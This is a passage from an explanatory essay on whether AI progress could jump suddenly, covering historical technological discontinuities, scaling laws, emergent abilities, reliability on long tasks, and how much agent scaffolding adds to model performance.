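Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could make someone very rich. The best evidence on how rare comes from AI Impacts' study of past technologies, which found ten clear jumps, each equal to a century or more of progress at the previous rate. In a typical example, the record span for suspension bridges grew by 3.8 meters a year from 1826 to 1929, and the George Washington Bridge then beat the record by more than 500 meters in 1931 (Korzekwa 2020, *Description vs simulated prediction*).

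Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes all ten and suggests causes for most of them:

| Event | What changed | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| First nonstop transatlantic flight | Crossing about four times faster than the best passenger ships | Airplanes finally had enough range |
| First intercontinental missiles | Moscow to New York in about 24 minutes instead of 14 hours | A missile that goes far enough has to be very fast |
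| Nuclear weapons | About 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight; earlier explosives reached about 2 | New physics, huge investment and a critical mass |
| YBCO superconductor | Worked at over 90 kelvin, up from about 30 | A new class of materials |
| George Washington Bridge | Span more than 500 meters longer than the record | Unclear; perhaps a new design theory and a valuable site |
| Steamship *Great Eastern* | About five times the weight of any earlier ship | One engineer's ambition |
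| Paris Gun | Shells reached 25 miles up, compared with about 1 | Germany wanted to frighten Paris |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 98 words in 16 hours; ships took over a week | A new way to send messages |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | Restored the link eight years after the first cable failed | The same technology, after a long search for support |
| Pyramid of Djoser | 62.5 meters tall; earlier structures had reached 13 | Unclear |

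The transatlantic flight is the closest parallel to Byrnes's argument. Airplanes had been getting faster for 16 years, but they couldn't compete for the transatlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. By then they were already far faster than ships. An unfamiliar kind of AI might likewise improve for years on small research problems before it could compete with language models. But people who tracked both airplanes and ships could have seen the jump coming, and Grace makes the same point about missiles.

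The study also offers some support for Christiano's view that progress is smoother where more people are trying to achieve it. Grace separates useful but secondary features of products, such as a ship's size, from measures closer to the purpose of an activity. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years of progress each, while the other 22 trends averaged 0.7, though these counts include doubtful cases.

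None of this directly gives the probability of a jump in AI. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one clear jump of a century or more, but AI Impacts had no formal procedure for selecting trends. It collected about ninety suggestions from Facebook, Quora, personal contacts, a bounty on its website and an image search for abrupt graphs, and left about fifty unfinished or unexamined. Because it chose cases that seemed likely to contain a jump and had usable data, it treats the 32 percent as roughly an upper bound.

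*A prior for technological discontinuities* surveyed 50 technologies and found big jumps in 8 to 24 percent of them, depending on how many doubtful cases are included. AI Impacts had studied eight of the same technologies and found clear, large jumps in three. But some of the 50 entries are as broad as robotics. A jump somewhere in such a field doesn't make one likely in any given technology within it, so the rate for individual technologies should be lower.

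The estimated chance of a jump also depends on whether one counts years or progress. In the AI Impacts study, a trend had about a 0.1 percent chance in any given year, or roughly 1 percent per decade, of a clear jump worth a century of progress at its previous rate. But those jumps accounted for about 14 percent of all progress. The second figure is more relevant to AGI, because the question is whether a certain amount of progress will come in one leap, and AI makes a lot of progress in a year. A century is also a very high threshold for such a fast-moving field. Lowering it to ten years raises the share of trends with a clear jump from 32 to 42 percent.

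A starting estimate of around 10 percent therefore seems reasonable. Some skeptics would lower it to about 5 percent, because AI is an old field with no obvious equivalent of nuclear physics, and because a jump near human level is less likely than a jump at any point. Arguments specific to AI could raise the estimate. AI Impacts found none of those it examined convincing, but it considers the question open.

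AI might progress faster after a jump than it did before. Fifteen of the 38 trends changed speed sharply at some point, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, and the pattern may not hold for AI.

### What profitable AI does to each side's case

The 2021 debate took place shortly after OpenAI released Codex, a model that writes code. Christiano thought Codex was a good demonstration but not yet useful. He expected a long series of slightly better coding assistants, with revenue starting below $10 million a year and then doubling annually. He also expected investment in AI to reach hundreds of billions or even trillions of dollars before AGI. Yudkowsky said that trillions in investment and revenue were "pretty darn prohibited" on his own view, mainly because he expected regulation to keep AI out of much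 of the economy.

AI has since become a major industry without reaching AGI as Ng defines it, which is closer to what Christiano expected. But his guess about coding was far too low. Starting from $10 million in 2022, annual doubling would give $160 million in 2026, and AI coding tools passed that long ago. Such fast growth still doesn't by itself amount to a sudden jump.

We can estimate how much this should count against a sudden takeoff by asking how large AI revenue could become before one. Suppose someone who expects a jump thinks it could come when general AI systems earn anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion a year, with equal chances for each of the six tenfold steps in that range. Once revenue passes $100 billion without a jump, four of the six steps are ruled out, so the evidence favors gradual progress by three to one. Someone who began at even odds should then put the chance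 of a jump at 25 percent.

Byrnes rejects this calculation because he doesn't consider language models an early form of AGI, so his theory has no implications for their revenue. He also thinks it was always obvious that AI without general intelligence could earn billions, since translation alone is reportedly a $60 billion industry. This is a fair objection to treating the first few billion dollars as evidence. But Byrnes has suggested that such AI might level off with an impact no greater than that of the internet or the automobile. If language models go well past that, he will have been wrong about something important, even if a new algorithm later causes a jump.

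Yudkowsky's view is harder to test because it allows for years of steady improvement before a sudden catastrophe, and until the catastrophe, that would look much like Christiano's forecast. Months after the debate, they found they could bet on how soon an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky thought an early win was slightly more likely than Christiano did. But an early win would mainly show that progress was fast, which Christiano also expects.

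As AI becomes profitable, more people are paid to look for improvements to language models, so a large, easy one is less likely to go unnoticed and cause a jump later. But Christiano said he would move toward Yudkowsky's view if an industry that had only ever spent $100 billion on research spent $1 trillion in a single year, because the new money could cause a jump, as DeepMind's did in Go. A jump could also come from a method that few people are working on. If nearly all the money goes into language models, a different algorithm could stay as neglected as computer Go was before AlphaGo, and when someone made it work, the data centers to run it would already exist.

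## Does making models larger produce smooth gains or sudden abilities?

AI companies have spent much of their money training larger language models with more text and compute. Christiano's argument suggests that progress should be smooth in such a crowded field. As models grow, their average error does fall steadily enough that researchers can forecast it to within a fraction of a percent. But some abilities, such as adding three-digit numbers, seemed to be missing from smaller models and then appeared in larger ones with little warning.

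### What a scaling law predicts

A language model works through a text and gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. To calculate it, researchers take the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and average this over a large sample of text. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the loss from the model's size, data or compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted this one for compute:

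L = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.05

L is the loss, and C is the training compute. C₀ is a constant that depends on the text and how the developers split it into tokens. The exponent, 0.05, determines how quickly the loss falls. The formula assumes developers divide their compute sensibly between a larger model and more data.

Ten times more compute multiplies the predicted loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a drop of 11 percent. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, so it typically gives the right token a probability of 13.5 percent. With ten times the compute, the loss would be 1.78 and the probability about 17 percent. Halving the loss would take about a million times more compute. These gains are small, but Kaplan and colleagues found that they stayed regular while compute grew by a factor of 100 million.

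Many later versions of the formula add a floor, the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute. The floor exists because nobody can predict every next word. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on deep-learning theory, gives the general form as L = L∞ + A × C^−α, where L∞ is the floor, A sets the size of the reducible part, and α is the exponent. If the floor were 1.5 in the example above and the exponent were still 0.05, ten times more compute would lower the loss only from 2.0 to 1.95. The exponent also differs between settings, so the formula describes a range of experiments rather than a law of nature.

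Within that range it can be very accurate. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the description of one model in the open Delphi series, reports a forecast the developers registered in advance. They predicted their largest model's loss to within 0.2 percent, using 300 times less compute than the final training run.

Such accuracy requires careful tuning. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained small models with many different settings, such as the size of each learning step. They could see no scaling law when they tried only four combinations of settings at each model size, but they got an accurate one with 256. The smooth curve therefore shows what well-tuned models achieve, and a developer who fixes badly tuned training settings may see a one-time gain unrelated to scale.

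### How a smooth average can hide a jump

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and very little of that text involves any one skill. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is part of the answer to a sum, and that a model suddenly goes from giving those tokens a probability of 1 percent to giving them 99 percent. It has learned arithmetic, but its average loss has fallen by less than 0.0005. For a model with a loss of 2.0, that is about 0.02 percent, a tenth of the margin of error in the Delphi forecast. Hundreds of skills could appear this abruptly, at different times, and the overall curve would still look smooth.

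Scores on individual tasks are much less regular than the loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 (39 percent). On the rest, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, varied erratically, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply. Some of this irregularity comes from the experiments. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, produced an erratic curve in one group's experiments and a clean one in another's, partly because the groups offered different numbers of answer choices. So 39 percent isn't a fixed share of all abilities, but it is low enough that we can't assume a given task will follow the loss.

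### The case for emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a graph, scores stay close to those of random guessing until the model reaches a certain size, and then rise well above it. They collected dozens of examples, including these:

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
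|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Benefiting from chain-of-thought prompts in math problems | LaMDA (Google) | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | PaLM (Google) | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

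Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size. The last row shows how hard these abilities were to predict. When the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on the word-sense test, its developers suggested that the design might be the problem and proposed a different one. Google then scored above chance with GPT-3's basic design and about eight times the compute.

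The thresholds in the table are not fixed. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models performed close to chance, while a version of PaLM less than half their size did better. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and design changes may explain this. The jumps may also look sharper than they are because companies train few models. The two GPT-3 models in the table differ more than 13-fold in compute, and OpenAI trained none in between, so even a gradual rise would look sudden on a graph.

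### How scoring can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets each digit right with probability p. If researchers accept only a perfect answer, the model scores p⁵. As p rises from 50 to 80 to 95 percent, the score rises from 3 to 33 to 77 percent. The average number of wrong digits changes much more smoothly, falling from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25.

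To test this, they asked four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. With all-or-nothing scoring, the ability seemed to emerge suddenly when the answer had four or five digits. They then scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct them. By this measure, performance improved smoothly with model size.

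They also kept the all-or-nothing scoring but asked many more questions, and found that even the smallest model did better than chance. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a 100-question test. Some abilities that seemed absent from small models were therefore present but too weak for a short test to detect.

Multiple-choice tests create jumps in another way. Suppose a question has two options, and successively larger models give the right one a probability of 45, 49, 51 and 55 percent. The usual grade is 0 for the first two models and 1 for the others. The Brier score, which here is the squared gap between the probability and 100 percent, falls gradually from 0.30 to 0.26, 0.24 and 0.20. When Schaeffer and colleagues used Brier scores on tasks where LaMDA had shown emergent abilities, the jumps disappeared. They also created "emergent" abilities in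 image-processing networks by counting an image as correct only if its error fell below a cutoff they chose.

More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities that others had identified in BIG-Bench appeared under just two scores, exact match and multiple-choice grade. But this figure would be high anyway if most BIG-Bench tasks used those scores. The experiments on GPT-3 and LaMDA are better evidence because they changed the scoring while keeping the models' outputs the same.

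The two sides were closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual improvement. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they had found that the loss improved while the scores were still flat, but they objected that this didn't explain when a score would start to rise sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may have real emergent abilities, and that their own work explains only some of the claimed ones.

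### Jumps that better scoring doesn't remove

Some abrupt changes remain when researchers replace accuracy with a continuous score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examines snapshots of models saved during training, including their results on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval. Performance began to improve only when the loss dropped below a certain level, whether it was measured by accuracy, the Brier score or the probability that the model gave to the right answer. Because the snapshots come from training, this is evidence that a model can acquire an ability partway through a single run.

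Even if an ability appears within a narrow range of loss, crossing that range can take a large increase in compute. Kaplan's formula implies that a model needs about 50 percent more compute to lower its loss by 2 percent. An ability that develops over that 2 percent drop could therefore take weeks of a long training run to emerge.

A model may also be too small to do a task at all. Transformers process text in a series of layers, and *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that they can't solve with fewer than a certain number of layers. Scoring the task differently would not help a model below that minimum. But the problem is artificial, and today's largest models have many layers, so it is unclear how often they run into such limits.

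In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small models hundreds of times with different random seeds. The seed determines a model's initial parameter values and the order of its training data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could do the longer sums and a group that mostly couldn't. The probability that a model ended up in the successful group rose gradually with size. The split remained when the researchers replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure of error.

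Both sides of the debate could be right. Suppose the chance of learning a skill is 20 percent at one model size, then 40, 60 and 80 percent at the next three. A company that trains one model of each size might see two failures followed by two successes. The jump would be real, because the third model can do something the second can't. But the chance of learning the skill rises smoothly with size, and the size at which the jump appears depends on luck.

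The probability itself can also change abruptly. Highly successful runs first appeared in models with three layers, although most runs at that size still failed. An ability can therefore become possible well before it becomes likely, and a company that trains one model per size could easily miss this.

It is less certain that the same thing happens in large models, because nobody can afford to train one hundreds of times. Zhao and colleagues approximated this by scrambling the last part of an existing half-billion-parameter language model and retraining it 80 times. On MMLU, the results again split into two groups. The difference between the groups was real, but it was not a large gain in intelligence, because the successful models had mainly learned to answer in multiple-choice format, and many of them scored near the 25 percent that guessing would give.

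### Forecasting an ability before it appears

If jumps came only from scoring, developers should be able to predict them from smaller models, and they have become better at this. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) fitted formulas that predict accuracy on 12 common benchmarks directly from training compute. The formulas have the form −log Q = A ÷ C^α, where Q is accuracy, C is compute, and A and α vary by benchmark. This form can produce an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, a steep middle and a slow finish. It predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute than those used to fit it, with an average error of about two percentage points.

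However, they fitted the formula only to models that already scored at least five points above chance, so it can predict how an ability will grow after it appears, but not when it will appear. The conditions were also unusually controlled. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that such trends often break down in realistic settings, where developers train their models in different ways.

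When small models score zero, there is no trend to extend. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get around this by making the test easier:

1. They give small models a hint, such as a worked solution with half the words blanked out.
2. They vary the size of the hint and record how the score changes. A bigger hint has much the same effect as a bigger model.
3. They fit one formula to all the results. In its simplest form, the score is an S-shaped function of β₁C + β₂H + β₃, where C is the logarithm of compute, H is the size of the hint, and the three βs are fitted constants.
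4. They set H to zero and use the formula to predict how a much larger model will do without help.

The researchers tried this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with the Delphi models. Without hints, the models scored close to zero until training compute reached 10²² operations. When shown half the solution, even models trained with about a thousandth of that compute scored above 7 percent. The researchers used models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to predict the score of a model trained with 10²³. Their prediction was within three points of the actual score, 25.9 percent. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same small models gave a prediction 13 points too low.

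This is good evidence that at least some apparent surprises are predictable. But the three-point result depended on a stronger model that had seen the solutions and helped choose each word of the small models' answers. Developers of the most capable models may have no stronger one to use. Hints made from blanked-out solutions don't require a stronger model, and forecasts based on simple hints of this kind also did well, but someone still has to write the solutions. More importantly, developers can't forecast an ability they haven't thought to test, and Wei and colleagues point out that nobody knows the full range of things a language model can do from a prompt.

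### A hundred steps in a row

All-or-nothing scoring matters most for long tasks. If a task takes 100 steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and one mistake ruins the whole, the chance of success is p¹⁰⁰. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, also turn this around and calculate how many steps a model can complete with probability s, which is ln(s) ÷ ln(p). The last column below uses s = 50 percent:

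| Success rate per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | about 7 |
| 99% | 37% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | about 693 |

Raising accuracy on single steps from 99 to 99.9 percent looks like a trivial gain at the end of a flattening curve, but it turns a system that usually fails the whole task into one that usually completes it. This relation between step accuracy and task success also matters for time horizons, which measure the length of task an AI can complete.

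Suppose a task takes 100 steps, and developers halve the error rate per step every year, starting from 10 percent. The chance of completing every step correctly rises from 0.003 percent to 0.6, 8, 28, 53 and 73 percent in successive years. By AI Impacts' measure, the rise from 0.6 to 8 percent is a discontinuity of more than 11 years if we treat the past trend as linear, but it is not a discontinuity if we treat the trend as exponential.

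The table doesn't show how long it will take to improve from one row to the next. If errors on each step fell only as fast as the loss in Kaplan's formula, raising per-step reliability from 99 to 99.9 percent would take about 10²⁰ times more compute, an unattainable amount. Errors on particular tasks can fall much faster, as they did in GPT-3's arithmetic, but anyone who predicts a sudden rise from this calculation also needs evidence that per-step reliability is improving quickly.

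The formula p¹⁰⁰ assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult, but mistakes often cluster. A model might get 99 percent of steps right because it does 99 tasks out of 100 perfectly and gets every step of the other one wrong. It would then complete 99 percent of tasks, not the 37 percent the formula predicts.

Reliability can also decline as a task goes on. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then gave them one word at a time and asked them to keep a running total of the numbers. Most models handled the first step almost perfectly, but even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 steps without a mistake less than half the time. Accuracy fell as the text grew longer, and it fell further when the text contained the model's own earlier mistakes. Those mistakes did not lower the accuracy of models that reasoned before answering.

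The formula also assumes that the model never corrects a mistake. If it catches and fixes nine mistakes out of ten, a success rate of 90 percent per step becomes 99 percent, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 0.003 to 37 percent. A rate of 99 percent per step becomes 99.9 percent, and the chance rises from 37 to 90 percent. Scaffolding can provide such checks, though some mistakes, such as deleting the only copy of a file, can't be undone. The checks don't make the curve any less steep, but the steep part comes sooner, while the model itself is still less reliable.

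In a task like this, the scoring creates the jump, and nothing abrupt needs to happen inside the model. The jump still matters, because users often care about exactly that score. If one digit of an account number is wrong, the money may go to a stranger, and a proof with one false step is invalid. Token edit distance would rate both answers as nearly perfect. Partial credit is more realistic for work such as translation, where a client can easily correct one bad word. The same steady improvement can therefore make AI useful quite suddenly in one job and gradually in another.

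The choice of measure also affects how much warning people get. At 95 percent success per step, a model completes the 100-step task about once in 170 attempts, so a company that tries it 20 times will probably see 20 failures and conclude that nothing has changed since the model succeeded at 90 percent of steps. If the company counted mistakes per step instead, it would see that they had fallen by half.

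## How much can scaffolding add, and how quickly?

Developers can also improve an AI system without retraining the model. Scaffolding, often called a "harness", is the software around a model that lets it plan, use tools, check its work and call itself repeatedly. A model that uses scaffolding to pursue a task over many steps is called an agent. If a model already has abilities that it can use only with better scaffolding, the system's capability could jump as soon as someone finishes writing that scaffolding.

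### How an agent loop works

In *Agentic Design Patterns Part 1*, a letter from March 2024, Ng compares using a model without scaffolding to asking someone to write an essay from start to finish without the backspace key. An agent loop lets the model go back. Suppose an online shop pays the wrong refund when a customer has used a discount code, and a programmer asks an agent to fix it:

1. The scaffold sends the model the bug report and asks for a plan. The model proposes to find the refund code, reproduce the error, fix it and run some tests.
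2. The model asks to search the shop's files for the word "refund". The model itself can only produce text, so the scaffold runs the search and adds the results to what the model reads next.
3. The model writes a fix and a test. A customer who bought a €50 shirt at 20 percent off should get €40 back. The scaffold runs the test, and the program pays €32.
4. The scaffold shows the model the failed test and asks what is wrong with the fix. The model notices that another part of the program had already applied the discount, so the new code applied it twice.
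5. The model revises the code, and the scaffold runs the tests again. The loop ends when they all pass, or after a set number of rounds.

Some loops give the model more detailed feedback. *Debug like a Human* (Zhong, Wang and Shang, 2024) describes LDB, a system that splits a failing program into small blocks and records the value of each variable after every block. The model then judges which block went wrong and rewrites the program, up to ten times.

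In an agent team, the scaffold calls one or more models several times with different instructions. The AI evaluation organization METR describes Triframe, a scaffold it uses in its tests, in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). Before each action, an advisor suggests a strategy, several actors propose what to do next, and several raters compare the proposals. Triframe carries out only the highest-rated proposal. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has one main agent that can start others to search files or plan. In the refund example, one agent could write the fix while a second writes the tests without seeing it. The second agent would be less likely to repeat the first one's misunderstanding.

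These methods work partly because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Suppose a model solves a problem in 48 percent of attempts, and tests catch every wrong answer. With five independent attempts, it would succeed about 96 percent of the time (1 − 0.52⁵). The real gain is smaller because a model that fails a hard problem once will probably fail it again. But a loop also gives the model new information, such as the €32 refund, that it couldn't have had when it wrote its first answer.

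Scaffolding doesn't change the model's parameters, so nobody has to wait for a training run. Anyone with access to the model can write a scaffold, and the gain is available as soon as the scaffold works.

### Ng's HumanEval comparison

In his letter, Ng, a leading advocate of gradual progress, describes a large gain from software alone. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 solved 48.1 percent with one attempt per problem, and the newer GPT-4 solved 67.0 percent. According to Ng, GPT-3.5 reached up to 95.1 percent in an agent loop. The loop therefore added up to 47 points to GPT-3.5's score, compared with 19 from switching to GPT-4. Ng concluded that agents might drive more progress that year than the next generation of models.

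However, the comparison was wrong. In *AI leaderboards are no longer useful*, Kapoor, Stroebl and Narayanan traced the 95.1 percent to LDB and found that GPT-3.5 had only debugged programs that GPT-4 had written as part of an earlier agent, Reflexion. The mistake began in the LDB paper, which said that GPT-3.5 had written the programs.

The results that Zhong and colleagues report for LDB on HumanEval show what the debugging itself added:

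| Who wrote the programs | Who debugged them | Score before | Score after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder | StarCoder | 39.0% | 39.6% | 0.6 |
| CodeLlama | CodeLlama | 49.4% | 55.5% | 6.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 73.8% | 82.9% | 9.1 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 87.2% | 89.6% | 2.4 |
| GPT-4 in Reflexion | GPT-3.5 | 91.5% | 95.1% | 3.6 |

The third row is the fair test of Ng's claim. The loop closed about two-thirds of the gap between GPT-3.5's score and GPT-4's score of 87.2 percent. That is a large gain for a piece of software, but smaller than the gain from the new model.

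Ng's figures also came from different teams, which used different prompts and different versions of the models. On a single attempt, GPT-4 scored 67.0 percent in OpenAI's original report, about 80 percent in *Reflexion* (2023), and 89.6 percent when Kapoor, Stroebl and Narayanan measured it again. Anyone who compares the 67.0 with the 95.1 will therefore credit the loop with improvements that came from elsewhere. The 95.1 percent was also hard to reproduce. When the three researchers ran the same combination five times, its best score was 91.5 percent.

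The agents also got more attempts and more compute than the models they were compared with. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) tested some much simpler methods. One reran the model up to five times if its program failed the example tests that come with each problem, making the output a little more random each time. Its accuracy was not significantly different from that of the best agent. The agents Reflexion and LDB cost over 50 percent more than this method, and LATS cost over 50 times more. Elaborate planning and self-criticism may therefore have added little to plain retries.

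Those retries depended on tests to determine when the software should stop, but much real work, such as writing a business plan, has no quick test of whether the result is good. Reflexion addressed this by having GPT-4 write its own tests, and raised GPT-4's score from 80 to 91 percent. But the method did less well on MBPP, another set of programming problems, and it can only be as good as the tests the model writes.

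HumanEval was also an easy test. It contains no real-world tasks, and models may have seen its problems during training. After these corrections, Ng's example fits his own view of AI progress better, because the loop helped but didn't improve results far more than a new generation of models did.

### How much training is a scaffold worth?

A gain of nine points on HumanEval is hard to compare with a gain on a different test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert such gains into training compute. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, works as follows:

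1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of compute C.
2. Add the scaffold and measure the score again.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the scaffold would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

GPT-4 probably took about ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5. If scores rise by the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute, Ng's original figures imply a compute-equivalent gain from scaffolding of 10^(47.0 ÷ 18.9), or about 300. The corrected figures for GPT-3.5 give 10^(9.1 ÷ 13.4), or about 5.

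Davidson and colleagues estimated the gains from many techniques, some of which include a small amount of extra training:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Compute needed per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought: the model reasons step by step | About 9 on some math tests | Up to 10 times as much |
| Toolformer: the model uses a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on math and factual questions; none on translation | About the same |
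| LATS: an agent explores many possible solutions | Over 10 on HumanEval | About 80 times as much |
| Verification: a second model picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a math test | About 200 times as much |
| AlphaCode: a million attempts at each problem instead of a thousand | Over 100 on a coding test | 1,000 times as much |

These multiples are large, but training compute also grows quickly. If developers increase it fivefold every year, a compute-equivalent gain of 5 equals one year of growth, and a gain of 20 equals just under two. AI Impacts sets its threshold for a substantial discontinuity at ten years of growth, which would require a gain of almost ten million. A scaffold could therefore improve AI overnight and still fall far short of that threshold.

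The measure also tends to overstate the benefit of scaffolds. Training compute improves a model at almost everything, while a calculator helps only with arithmetic. A figure can also be high because extra training barely helps on a particular test, even if the scaffold doesn't help much. Many estimates rest on very little data. Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of about 400 for LATS on one question-answering test by extending a line through just two points, and called the result very uncertain.

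For some tasks the measure doesn't work at all. Researchers built an agent from several copies of GPT-4 that planned chemical experiments and sent instructions to a laboratory robot. Without the scaffold, the model couldn't have handled any liquid, however long its developers had trained it. Scaffolding makes the sharpest difference in cases like this, because it takes the system from no ability to some ability in one step.

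### The same model in different scaffolds

By 2026, nearly every serious test of agents used some kind of loop, so the comparisons that matter now are between scaffolds. Some differences are still very large. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the code and data from published research and asked them to reproduce the results. GPT-5.4 did worst in a scaffold called CORE-Agent, where it completed 51.3 percent of the 39 tasks, compared with 94.9 percent in OpenAI's own Codex. Claude Opus 4.6 did best in CORE-Agent, where it completed every task, compared with 92.3 percent in Anthropic's Claude Code.

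GPT-5.4's 44-point gap is good evidence that the wrong scaffold can hide a model's ability. It is weaker evidence of how much a new scaffold could add, because anyone using GPT-5.4 in Codex already had the higher-scoring setup. To learn whether much unused ability remains, researchers need to compare heavily engineered scaffolds with simple ones that work.

METR compared scaffolds using time horizons, which measure tasks by how long they take people. It ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a basic loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. METR then resampled the results many times to check how much depended on chance. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7 percent of the samples, no better than chance. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe, another scaffold, in only 14.5 percent. METR points out that Claude Code and Codex were built for people who check in on the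 agent's work, while its own tests leave the agent alone. Even so, the engineering behind these products produced no measurable gain in the length of the tasks the models could complete by themselves.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) draw the opposite conclusion in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, arguing that on long tasks the choice of scaffold often matters more than the choice among leading models. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in the same scaffold. When Opus 4.5 moved from that scaffold to Claude Code, its score rose by 9.5 points, from 45.9 to 55.4 percent. On Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, an automated search for a better scaffold raised GPT-5.4's score from 69.7 to 77.0 percent.

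Zhang and colleagues say that an experiment varying both models and scaffolds could refute their thesis if it found that models matter more. A few months later, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in three scaffolds on 642 corrected tasks. Changing the scaffold moved GLM-5.3's score by 0.9 points, Kimi K3's by 1.7 and the weaker Inkling's by 7.5. The model explained 2.7 percent of the variation in success, and the scaffold 0.3 percent. This counts against the thesis but doesn't settle it. Two models scored at least 95 percent in every scaffold, which left little room for improvement, and Inkling's weakness increased the share that the model explained. The scaffold had a larger effect on token use, with Kimi K3 using twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another.

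Scaffolds mattered more on a different test. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on questions that require searching the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's scores with the best and worst scaffolds were 28 points apart, or 14 points if runs interrupted by a software fault count as failures. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but found no such pattern. However, the simplest scaffold had a different set of tools from the others. Starace had also turned off the models' built-in reasoning, and a scaffold that adds a planning step may have been making up for its absence.

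Small score differences between scaffolds are often due to chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested models on 15 customer-service tasks. Switching scaffolds changed GPT-4o's score by up to four tasks, but rerunning another model in the same scaffold changed its score by two. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) adds that a new scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves without raising the total number solved.

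### One agent or many?

A team of agents typically uses more compute than a single agent, so a fair comparison has to give both the same amount. Tran and Kiela (2026) did this in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* for questions that require linking several facts, and a single agent matched or beat the teams. Their explanation is that when one agent summarizes a problem for another, the summary can lose information about the problem but can't add any. Teams become more competitive when a single agent is given more text than it can use well.

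*PACE* (2026) pooled hundreds of comparisons and found a similar pattern. Teams of agents scored 3.2 points lower on average than a single agent making one attempt. One study supplied half of those comparisons, and the gap shrinks to 1 point if every study counts equally. Teams scored 5.1 points lower than methods that sampled several answers from a single agent, and beat them only 24 percent of the time. Teams helped with financial research that agents could divide among themselves, but hurt on software and planning tasks where each step depended on the last.

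Other researchers have found small advantages for teams of agents. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports that voting among one model's answers scored 68.7 percent at best. With roughly similar compute, agents that debated each other scored 70.0 percent, and a layered system that combined several agents' answers scored 71.4 percent.

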